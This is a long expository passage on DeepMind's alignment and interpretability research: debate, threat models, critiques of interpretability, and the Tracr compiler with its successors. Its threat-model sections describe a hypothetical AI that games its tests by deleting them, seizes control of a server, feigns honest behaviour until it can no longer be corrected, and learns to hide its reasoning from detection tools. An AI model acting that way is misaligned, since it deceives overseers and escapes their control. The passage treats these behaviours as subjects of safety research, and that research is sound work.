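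The plan starts from the usual way of building an AI assistant, which is to train a model on a large amount of text and then on tasks that people judge. The judges may overlook errors, the model's reasoning may stay hidden, and a model that reasons well in one situation may fail in another. The team therefore wanted to help people supervise models, for example by having AI systems criticise each other's answers. It also wanted a model's explanations to match its true reasoning, and it wanted to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is known as red teaming.

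Shah and Irving thought that none of these measures would work alone. Suppose a model recommends a supplier only because it comes first on a list. When a user asks why, the model answers that this supplier is the cheapest, which is true. A second model can check the prices and a human judge will be satisfied, but nobody learns that the model would have recommended the first supplier at any price. Shah and Irving called it rationalisation when a model decides first and produces a justification afterwards. Better oversight of the stated argument doesn't help, because that argument did not cause the decision.

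Even a faithful explanation could be too long for a supervisor to read without help. Shah and Irving thought that a full record of a strong system's reasoning might run to terabytes even after compression. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 1,200 years to read one terabyte of plain English. The team proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The possible debates form an enormous tree, and the judge follows only one path through it. Training is supposed to make that path reflect the whole tree, so that a flaw anywhere in the reasoning comes up in the debate. If good interpretability tools became available, the judge could also use them to inspect the debaters' internal reasoning.

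The argument strongly supports seeking explanations that match a model's reasoning, but it gives weaker support to interpretability in particular. Shah and Irving gave interpretability as one of two ways to get such explanations. The other was to have models reason explicitly, in a form people can read.

### What eight team members thought of the arguments for ruin

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Two months later, Vika reported what eight members of the Alignment Team thought of them in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Nine of the arguments concerned interpretability. The table counts only the opinions that members explained in a comment, so each row adds up to fewer than eight.

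| Yudkowsky's argument | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear or not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what is going on inside large networks | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Finding out that a medium-strength system plans to kill us does not tell us how to build a stronger one that doesn't | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Training against thoughts that a tool detects also trains against detection | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The world is too complicated for people to judge an AI's outputs by their consequences | 2 | 0 | 0 |
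| No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An AI's behaviour cannot reveal what it wants to hide | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Imitating human text becomes powerful enough only if it creates an intelligence that does more than imitate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An AI thinks in utterly alien ways | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ninth argument, that a powerful AI will consider options people cannot foresee, received no comments but was among those with the most agreement.

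The members were less pessimistic about interpretability than these numbers suggest. All four who commented on the second argument mostly agreed with it, but they also thought such a discovery would be useful, or that interpretability could prevent the situation. One hoped people who used interpretability to supervise training would never end up with a system that was planning to kill them. Another expected conclusive evidence of such a plan to change the whole debate among AI companies and governments. Vika conceded that people often agreed with an argument but not with how serious its implications were, and that the survey should have asked them to rate the two separately.

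The members disagreed more about an argument from another part of the list, that nobody knows how to give a system particular inner properties or check that it has them. Three of those who commented agreed or mostly agreed, one of them because interpretability was not yet good enough. The two who mostly disagreed thought interpretability could eventually solve the problem.

The argument about training against detection directly threatens the team's plans. If a tool flags a deceptive thought and the designers train the model until the flag disappears, the training may remove the thought, or it may teach the model to represent the thought in a way the tool misses. One member objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if the second outcome were certain, when it is unclear which one training would produce. Another wasn't sure how much of a problem it would be in practice. The post listed possible implications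 for the team's work, including studying this question experimentally and doing more mechanistic interpretability and process-based feedback.

The survey covered only part of the team, and some members responded to short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's full text. Still, it shows that the interest in interpretability came from members' view that people understood little of what happens inside large networks and that it was worth trying to change that, not from confidence in existing tools.

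### From a training mistake to a catastrophe

In the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model, which describes how people build AGI, and a risk model, which describes how AGI leads to catastrophe. The development model helps ensure that a proposed solution applies to real systems, and the risk model helps researchers find solutions. Shah noted in the slides that nobody yet had compelling examples of either.

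In November 2022, Zachary Kenton, Shah and six others published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which gives a threat model that the whole group found plausible. They had reviewed existing threat models and asked which account would most likely be right if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. Their threat model is therefore not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

For example, suppose a company trains an AI system to repair software and rewards it when a repair passes a set of tests.

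The system could acquire the wrong goal through specification gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in what people reward. If the tests overlook security holes, for example, it may learn to make quick repairs that pass but leave the software open to attack. Kenton and colleagues counted a failure as specification gaming if the training feedback was bad. They called feedback good if it rewarded exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They acknowledged that this definition is strict, since a failure would count as specification gaming if just one reward among a huge number was wrong, even if that reward made no difference.

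The other possible cause is goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even if every reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explained that the system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. The software system might learn to make tests pass when its designers wanted the software to work. Both goals lead to the same repairs in training, but if the company later lets the system edit the tests, the system can reach its own goal by deleting them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classified this as a specific kind of robustness failure, different from an ordinary breakdown because the system still acts competently. The maze agent that learned to follow the floor instead of the pill is a simple case, since all its rewards in training were correct.

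The next step in this threat model is power-seeking. The dangerous system is a consequentialist, meaning it chooses between plans by comparing their likely outcomes. It may find that more computers, money or permissions would help with almost any goal. The software system might try to get control of the server that runs the tests, although nobody rewarded it for having power.

Deceptive alignment explains why nobody stops the system in time. If the system expects its designers to correct its goal once they discover it, its best plan is to make honest repairs for as long as they can still intervene. Its good behaviour then looks like evidence that training has worked.

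Kenton and colleagues found that five of the threat models they reviewed involved both sources of misalignment and led to catastrophe through power-seeking. They saw this as a sign that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. This agreement is only weak evidence that the account is true, because the five models come from a small field whose members read each other's work, and one of them is Shah's own. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Shah thinks the existing arguments make this plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

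### Where reading a model's reasoning could interrupt the process

Better tests might not be enough, because a deceptively aligned system can produce exactly the outputs that a well-motivated one would choose. Kenton and colleagues noted that rewarding those outputs would still meet the definition of good feedback. Even perfect feedback on outputs therefore creates no training pressure to remove the system's hidden goal.

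Reading the system's reasoning could help during training, because people could respond to the reasoning as well as to the result. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, about a researcher who went on to lead Anthropic's interpretability work, had already given this as a reason to develop interpretability. In the software example, the company could penalise a repair that relied on a gap in the tests, even if nobody had noticed the gap. After training, the company could check whether the system aims at working software or at passing tests, which it can't tell from the repairs so far. If the system had begun planning to take control of the test server, evidence of the plan would give the company grounds to shut the system down.

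In the discussion below *Clarifying AI X-risk*, one of its authors explained why the group's threat model includes deception, giving a personal guess of about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The assumption also suggests that if the system "knows" it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers need a way to extract that knowledge, and don't have to work out all of human values and build them into the system.

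A critic replied that a model might deceive people without ever thinking about deception, much as people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. When people rate a model's answers, training rewards the ones that mislead the raters, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. A model could pick up misleading habits this way, and a tool that searched for thoughts about deception would not detect them.

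The author accepted that this was plausible and proposed a weaker condition, that at some point the system computes some kind of reason why the deceptive action is better and acts on it. The critic agreed with the basic idea but pointed out that a capable system often rules out whole groups of actions without computing anything about them, so it might never consider the honest action. This exchange makes the task for interpretability look harder, because a learned habit of preferring flattering answers might look like any other part of the network, whereas a written-out plan would be easy to recognise once found.

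Interpretability also helps less with the other route to catastrophe in the group's classification, in which society comes to depend on many interacting AI systems that it can't easily stop. Each system might reason acceptably even if their combined effect is disastrous.

### Would other methods do the job better?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps, made the most detailed case against these hopes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). The post responds to Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. Segerie deliberately overstated the post's claims to start a discussion. The main claim is that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it.

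| Proposed use of interpretability | What Segerie would do instead |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a model is deceptive | Prompt it in many ways, attack it with difficult inputs and check its answers for consistency |
| Give feedback on reasoning | Train models to work in explicit steps and read what they write |
| Predict what future systems can do | Test behaviour and follow current research |
| Persuade companies to cooperate or slow down | Work on governance and public outreach |
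| Learn new facts from a model | Study what it does |

The first row matters most for the alignment team. Segerie cited an eight-level scale of interpretability by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Only the top two levels would help against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second level. Hubinger had also argued that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it might still take the chance if one came.

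Segerie also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing everything it represents and looking for dangerous items. An activation that responds to guns might belong to a model that would use one, or to a model that can recognise one in a photograph. The AlphaZero probes had a similar limitation, since they could detect a concept in the network without showing how the network used it.

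Segerie cited the chess study as evidence that interpretability teaches people nothing new, because the researchers had probed for concepts that Stockfish already contained. But they had also searched for patterns without labels, which Segerie's description leaves out. Schut and colleagues later taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts, which is a partial counterexample. They used interpretability to select what to teach, but the grandmasters learned it from AlphaZero's moves in chosen positions, so the result also partly supports Segerie.

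Shah, whom Segerie quoted, had already raised a different problem with checking finished models. If the check finds nothing wrong, the model would have been safe without it. If the check finds that the model would kill everyone, its designers don't deploy it, but a less careful company may build a similar one. One possible answer, from the survey comments, is that proof that an existing model was trying to kill people might also persuade the less careful company. Segerie thought governance work would persuade people more directly, and that such evidence would probably come too late.

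### How Shah and others replied

Hubinger accepted that detecting deception with interpretability would be very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder. Segerie had proposed reading the steps a model writes down before it answers, which is close to the hiring post's idea of explicit reasoning. Hubinger objected that a model doesn't have to write down its deception legibly, and that if it did, training it to stop might only teach it to hide the deception better. Interpretability might instead let designers select directly for the kind of thinking they want. But that proposal has Yudkowsky's problem of training against detection, so giving feedback on reasoning instead of outputs isn't enough to solve the problem in either approach.

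Another objection was that understanding models would help make them more powerful. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that interpretability will first expose design flaws that companies could fix to improve their systems, and only later expose anything about alignment. Segerie agreed that this was a danger and added that partial understanding could give people a false sense of control. Shah replied that the worries about dual use and about models learning to trick the tools apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie then said that most alignment work was less important than governance. Their disagreement was therefore partly about whether DeepMind's safety researchers should be trying to build aligned models, which interpretability results could not settle.

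A comment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more damaging to the specific plan of May 2022. Greenblatt argued that bottom-up, mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful, accounting for about 90% of the optimisation that training put into a model. Greenblatt estimated that such an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing work fell far short of this standard, even on components researchers had picked because they were easy to explain. Greenblatt saw a clearer use for methods that start from high-level questions about a model and don't need a complete explanation.

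Shah mostly agreed, and said this was partly why he spoke of "interpretability" rather than "mechanistic interpretability", since he had a much wider range of work in mind. That weakens the case for copying Anthropic's 2022 approach, but not the case for reading models' reasoning. A debate judge, for instance, doesn't need 200,000 pages about a model, but might benefit from a reliable tool that shows which topics the model is considering as it answers.

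This was one of the examples Shah gave when he described interpretability as mainly a bet on "new affordances", meaning new things researchers could do with a model and then use to build alignment techniques. Another was a tool that finds the consideration a model's answer depends on, so that red teams can construct cases where the model gets it wrong. Researchers might also use interpretability after a serious incident to find out whether the model had deceived people, exploited a flawed reward or lacked a fact. Shah did not claim to know which of these would work. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point using the example of electricity, whose uses would have been very hard to describe before anyone understood it.

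This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but accepting it requires more patience than the Alignment Team's own rule for new projects suggests. That rule was meant to keep people from pursuing interesting ideas that never connected with the danger. Shah now said that he usually didn't try hard to work backwards from eventual uses to current work, because nobody could predict what tools researchers would have after several more years. Such an argument can justify almost any promising line of research, and it includes no criterion for failure. As a partial safeguard, Shah proposed applying interpretability to practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, where researchers will fail if they have misunderstood the model.

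## How does Tracr build a transformer whose workings are known?

When researchers explain how a trained network works, they have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. McGrath and colleagues could measure how well a probe predicted king safety, but they could not look up whether AlphaZero's network calculates it. Even explanations tested with careful causal experiments can be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of induction heads, Anthropic's explanation of in-context learning, which other researchers later had to modify even for small networks. The paper compares interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

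In January 2023, DeepMind researchers released Tracr, which makes networks whose workings are known from the start. A person writes a short program, and Tracr calculates weights that make a transformer carry it out, without any training. Tracr is a compiler, but it translates readable code into the weights of a neural network instead of instructions for a processor. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the network and compare the result with the program. The program provides the ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on the method under test.

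### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but will be single letters here. It keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer adds its results to these numbers instead of replacing them, as in AlphaZero's network. The running total, called the residual stream, works as shared memory for the layers.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position i, it gives every position j a score s_ij and turns the scores into weights:

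a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + …).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer uses them to average information from all the positions, and adds the average to the residual stream at position i. Each such calculation is called an attention head, and a layer can contain several.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero as AlphaZero's layers do.

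### A programming language for transformers

Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They designed each RASP operation to match something a transformer can do. They could use a RASP program to predict how many layers and heads a transformer would need for a task, and when they trained several transformers, they found that these predictions helped.

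Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Tripling the indices, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

Moving information between positions takes two operations, which together correspond to an attention head. The operation `select` determines which positions each position looks at, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the selected positions. Lindner and colleagues' main example uses both to calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

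```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, all positions whose index is no larger than its own. The third averages the marks over that selection. For the input x, a, c, x, the program gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2:

| Index | Token | `is_x` | Selected tokens | `frac_prevs` |
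|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 2/4 = 1/2 |

### From the program to the weights

Tracr first traces the program to find which variables depend on which others. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, `prevs` on the indices, and `frac_prevs` on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

Tracr then works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the user fixes the set of tokens and the maximum input length in advance. For example, with the tokens x and y and at most three positions, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

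Tracr stores each variable in the residual stream in one of two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that contains the value itself. In the example, tokens and indices are categorical, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical.

Next, Tracr turns each operation into a piece of a transformer. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block. With categorical inputs, the block works as a lookup table, and with numerical ones it approximates the function by dividing the inputs into small ranges. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head. The head's scores start as 1 for selected positions and 0 for the rest, and Tracr multiplies them by 100. In the example, the scores for the third position are 100, 100, 100 and 0. The formula for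 attention weights turns these into almost exactly 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the weighted average of `is_x` is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1/3.

A RASP program may also select no positions, but the weights in the attention head that implements the selection must still add up to 1. Tracr solves this by starting every input with an extra marker, which has a score of 50 in that head. If the program selects any token, that token scores 100 and the marker gets almost no weight. If it selects none, the other tokens all score 0 and the marker gets almost all the weight.

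Tracr then arranges the blocks in layers. Its transformers always start with an attention layer, but the head in the example needs `is_x`, which an MLP block has to calculate first. The first attention layer therefore does nothing, the first MLP layer calculates `is_x`, the second attention layer calculates `frac_prevs`, and the second MLP layer does nothing. Tracr finds this arrangement with simple rules that always put the blocks in a correct order but sometimes use more layers than necessary.

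Tracr also reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network. The example network has 14 dimensions: six for the tokens (a, b, c, x, the start marker and padding), five for the indices, one that always contains 1, and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Once the dimensions are assigned, Tracr can fill in the weight matrices.

Researchers can follow every step as the finished network processes x, a, c, x. At the third position, the residual stream starts with a 1 in the dimensions for the letter c, index 2 and the constant. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` at the two positions with an x and leaves it at 0 at the third position. The second attention layer then writes 1/3 at the third position into `frac_prevs`, the dimension that holds the network's output.

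Lindner and colleagues proposed testing probes on compiled networks, because researchers can check the program to see whether the network uses the information a probe detects. In their example, a probe could detect the letter c at every layer, even though replacing c with b would not change the output.

### Why Tracr does not accept every RASP program

RASP lets programmers combine two selections with "and" or "or", but Tracr doesn't. A simple way to combine them in an attention head would be to add their scores. A position that meets both conditions then scores 2, and one that meets only one scores 1. Multiplying by 100 turns these scores into 200 and 100, so practically all the weight goes to positions that meet both conditions. This works for "and", but "or" should treat all these positions equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that, when the two selections use separate variables, no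 choice of scores in a single head solves this problem except in very restricted cases.

Programmers can get around the restriction by first combining variables into pairs, but this requires many more dimensions. Two categorical variables with ten values each need 20 dimensions together, while a single variable for their pairs needs 100. After rewriting a few programs, Lindner and colleagues could compile solutions to all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking whether brackets match.

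### Compressing the network to study superposition

Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, which makes compiled networks easy to read, but trained networks probably don't work this way. Many researchers think trained networks exhibit superposition, meaning they store more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the network stores (1, 0). The dot products of this with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present, the network stores their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

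Researchers had mostly studied superposition in networks with one or two layers and very simple tasks. Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to study it in transformers that carry out several steps. They took a compiled network with D dimensions and trained a matrix W to squeeze its residual stream into a smaller number, d. Each layer used W to write to the smaller stream and the same matrix, transposed, to read from it. All other weights stayed fixed. Training minimised

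error in the final output + Σ (original layer output − compressed layer output)²,

where the sum runs over the layers. The second part was meant to keep the compressed network close to the original calculation.

The network that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with six dimensions as with its original 14, and got worse below six. In a version with eight dimensions, the features that matter most (the letter x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had separate dimensions. This version no longer stored the letters a, b and c, which the task does not need. The five indices shared directions, which the theory of superposition would predict because each position has only one index.

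The letter x and `is_x` also partly overlapped, probably because they carry nearly the same information. Lindner and colleagues thought this went beyond earlier work on superposition, because the variables in a program often depend on each other.

In a second experiment, which went less smoothly, the researchers compiled a program that sorts a list of different numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one. In the list 3, 5, 4, 2, two numbers are smaller than 4, so 4 belongs at index 2. To count them, an attention head gives equal weight to the start marker and to each of the w smaller numbers. The marker's weight is 1/(1 + w), here 1/3, and the next MLP layer recovers w by calculating 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The compiled network stores the result as a categorical variable, with one dimension for each possible target position.

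The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layers produced different outputs from the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The difference came from the target position, which the compressed network seemed to store as a single number instead of a category.

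Training changed how the network stored a variable, even though only one matrix could change and the training penalised differences at every layer. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, which is a serious problem for using compression to make Tracr's networks more realistic. Lindner and colleagues called this a setback but also an opportunity, since such differences could show which representations training tends to produce.

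### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that RASP covers only part of what language models do. A RASP program returns a definite answer, but a language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components only make some tokens slightly more or less likely. Attention in RASP either includes a position or leaves it out, while a trained network can weight positions in any proportion.

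Compiled networks are also inefficient, because they reserve dimensions for a variable even in layers that do not use it. They are too easy to read, because each feature lines up with particular dimensions and a person can often understand the network just by looking at its activations. An interpretability tool could do well by exploiting this and then fail on a trained network. A tool that relied on something only trained networks have could also fail on a compiled network but work on a trained one.

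The researchers expected that nobody would ever compile a full language model with Tracr and described tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Failing on a network this simple is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes still has to be tested on something more realistic.

### Marking an automatic method

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used Tracr for such a test. The paper introduced ACDC, an algorithm that looks for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. ACDC treats the network as a graph of components and the connections between them. Starting from the output, it goes through the connections one at a time and replaces the value each carries with the value from a different input. If this changes the output by less than a chosen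 threshold, ACDC removes the connection. The connections that remain are the proposed circuit.

On trained networks, the researchers could compare ACDC's circuits only with those that other people had worked out by hand. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for one task, all of which earlier researchers had already identified. But those earlier researchers could have missed something or been wrong.

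Two Tracr networks gave firmer answers. One calculated the fraction of x's using a circuit of 10 connections, and the other reversed a list using a circuit of 15. ACDC recovered both circuits poorly in its standard setting, which replaces values with those from other inputs. When it replaced values with zeros, it recovered both perfectly at any threshold above zero.

In a trained network, however, zeros gave far worse results on the task of completing documentation for computer code, and left 177 connections, compared with 98 in the standard setting. Zeros may work well on Tracr's networks because a zero there usually means that a feature is absent, while in a trained network it can be an abnormal value. The test showed that ACDC is sensitive to this choice, but researchers who used Tracr's networks to tune the method would have chosen the wrong setting for the trained network.

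Circuit-finding methods can also get a perfect score on Tracr too easily. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for a different method on four compiled tasks. Each compiled network does only one task, so its circuit is always active, and any active component is likely to be part of it.

### Trained networks with a known circuit

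In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make networks whose workings are known, like Tracr's, but whose weights are more realistic. They objected that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Compressing the residual stream doesn't fix this, because components that contain only zeros still contain only zeros afterwards.

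Their solution was to train a new network to copy the circuit of a compiled one. They matched each component in the Tracr network with one in the new network. They then ran both networks on the same input, but replaced the outputs of one matched pair with what those components would have produced for a second input. Training penalised the new network if its answer then differed from the Tracr network's. To do well, the new network needed each component to perform the same function as its counterpart.

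An earlier version of this technique never tested components that had no counterpart, so those could take over part of the calculation unnoticed. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of these components too, and penalised any change in the final answer. In their tests, components outside the circuit then had little effect, whereas with the earlier version they often had a large one.

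The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 with circuits from Tracr and one with a simplified circuit from research on GPT-2. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. On 16 of them, ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two on a handful of tasks. On the same 16, ACDC was not significantly better than a third method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters.

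This ranking may partly depend on how the researchers trained the networks. They continued until the networks passed every replacement test, which left very small gradients, and they suspected this put some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. The answer key is also imperfect, because some components outside the intended circuits affected the result when the researchers set their outputs to zero, though many researchers consider this test unreliable. Each network performs only one small task, so InterpBench, like Tracr, is better at exposing weak methods than at showing that a method will work on a language model.

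### Would training find the same program?

Tracr's networks show what a transformer could do, but ordinary training may never produce them. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) studied this gap with a new language and compiler, also from Google DeepMind. Programs in ALTA can contain loops, which the compiler implements by reusing the same layer. ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of values, with short lists of rules. One of its programs, which turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values but needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions in its MLP layers.

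One task was to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. An ALTA program can do this for any length by going through the sequence and switching its answer at every 1. Another program counts all the ones at once and looks up whether the total is even, so it fails on a total of 21 if it has learned only totals up to 20.

Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 20 digits and tested them on longer ones. The transformers handled some longer sequences, but failed on those with more 1s than they had seen in training. They behaved like the counting program, although the step-by-step program needs fewer rules. The researchers noted that training seemed to favour the program with fewer layers of calculation. On the command task too, a compiled network got everything right while trained networks generalised poorly. The fact that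 a program compiles into a transformer is therefore weak evidence that a trained network works the same way, even if both give the same answers on familiar inputs.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, recovering RASP programs from small transformers with ordinary training. Others had already trained models to recover RASP programs from weights, but only from weights that Tracr had produced.

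Their method first translates the whole network into a program in a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a simplified formula can replace the network's layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations and that Tracr leaves out. This program can be enormous because it lists every path information can take through the layers. The method then removes parts that hardly affect the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select the same token". The researchers counted a result as successful if the short program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

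For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. The shortened program averages the letters so far to get each one's share, then chooses the letter with the largest share. This is almost the same calculation as Tracr's example with the fraction of x's, but this network learned it in training.

Success depended on whether a network could handle longer inputs than those it had trained on:

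| Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Programs recovered for all 8 tasks | None recovered, 3 tasks |
| Formal languages, such as matched brackets | Programs recovered for 9 of 14 | None recovered, 3 languages |

These results make Tracr's networks look less artificial than Shaw and colleagues' results do. Some trained transformers contain short RASP-like programs, and those transformers tend to have learned a general rule. But the researchers chose the network that generalised best for each task, and all the tasks have clear rules. They thought a simple RASP program was unlikely to describe a whole language model, though a model might contain such programs for particular tasks. They left testing this to future work.

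### Compiling into language models

Lindner and colleagues suggested adapting Tracr to replace part of a trained model with a compiled component, which would test whether researchers understood that part. Later researchers have put programs into language models, but mainly to give the models new abilities. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a language model to carry out three RASP algorithms. They could then decode the programs' variables from part of the model's residual stream.

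In November 2026, *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) went further than Tracr by compiling exact circuits into language models without training. It lists Tracr's assumptions, which are constant terms in the MLP layers, a fixed code for each position and a residual stream that no layer rescales. Transformers have changed since Tracr, and current designs often lack these features. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a compiler that starts from a trained network instead of a program and embeds the network's calculations in a larger model.

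Language models can now also do some of the compiling themselves. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write, in a single reply and without running any code, the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle returns a ball. In the original experiment, by researchers at MIT, Astra produced a network in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated a Breakout network by Astra back into Python code, using the weights and the rules of the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

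Goworek and colleagues suggested that such networks could provide more varied test cases than Tracr's, on more realistic tasks. But these networks share Tracr's main weakness. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks, and found that 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. The approach also works much worse when there is no obvious program to write. Astra's networks classified only 50% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 82% for simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit, and 97% for a trained network of the same design. Trained networks are most useful, and hardest to explain, on tasks like this one, where nobody can write down the rules.

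## How did separate projects become one safety programme by early 2023?

Two of Tracr's six authors, Tom McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik, had also worked on DeepMind's studies of coin-tossing networks and maze agents. They and their colleagues published such studies separately in 2020 and 2021, with different methods and aims. In March 2023, two months after Tracr, the alignment team presented a plan that gave interpretability a defined purpose, a leader and a high priority. But the plan covered only part of DeepMind's interpretability research. Later accounts differ somewhat on who started the work.

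### The plan of March 2023

Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah published the plan as slides from a talk Krakovna had given at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Krakovna, whose forum name is Vika, gives the publication date as 7 March 2023 in her collection of the team's posts.

Krakovna and Shah made the November 2022 threat model more specific. They expected AGI to come from foundation models, which are large networks, such as language models, that learn from very broad data. Companies would make these models bigger and then adjust them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The team thought a power-seeking system would arise mainly during RLHF, because this stage tends to make models more goal-directed. It said people might not notice because the system would hide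 its goals and because interpretability is hard.

The plan divided alignment research into components, which are the parts of an aligned system, and enablers, which make the components easier to get right. In this plan, the enablers were ways to detect models with dangerous properties.

| Part of the plan | Aim | Work listed |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Reward what people actually want, even when it is hard to judge | Sparrow (a DeepMind chatbot that learned from human feedback), debate, process-based feedback |
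| Components | Make sure the model learns the intended goal | Reducing goal misgeneralisation, red teaming |
| Enablers | Detect misaligned reasoning | Mechanistic interpretability, cross-examining a model and checking its answers for consistency |
| Enablers | Detect sudden changes in ability | Capability evaluations, predicting abrupt changes during training |
| Enablers | Detect goal-directedness | No specific project |

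Krakovna and Shah pictured training as a path through a space of possible models. In this picture, the path by default ends among capable models that cause catastrophic harm. The team wanted to find a decisive point on the path, such as one where training rewarded deception, and steer from there towards an aligned model. Interpretability could help find that point. The techniques would not have to work on a misaligned superintelligence, because the team would use them before training produced one.

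The two researchers thought that people had most of the advantages during training because they could start again, choose all the data a model sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. A reader objected that the model only has to win once. Another participant replied that people also have to win only once, if an aligned system can then end the period of danger. The claim about interpretability was still a hope at that point, because deliberately changing a model's goals would require a good explanation of them, and researchers had no reliable way to check such explanations.

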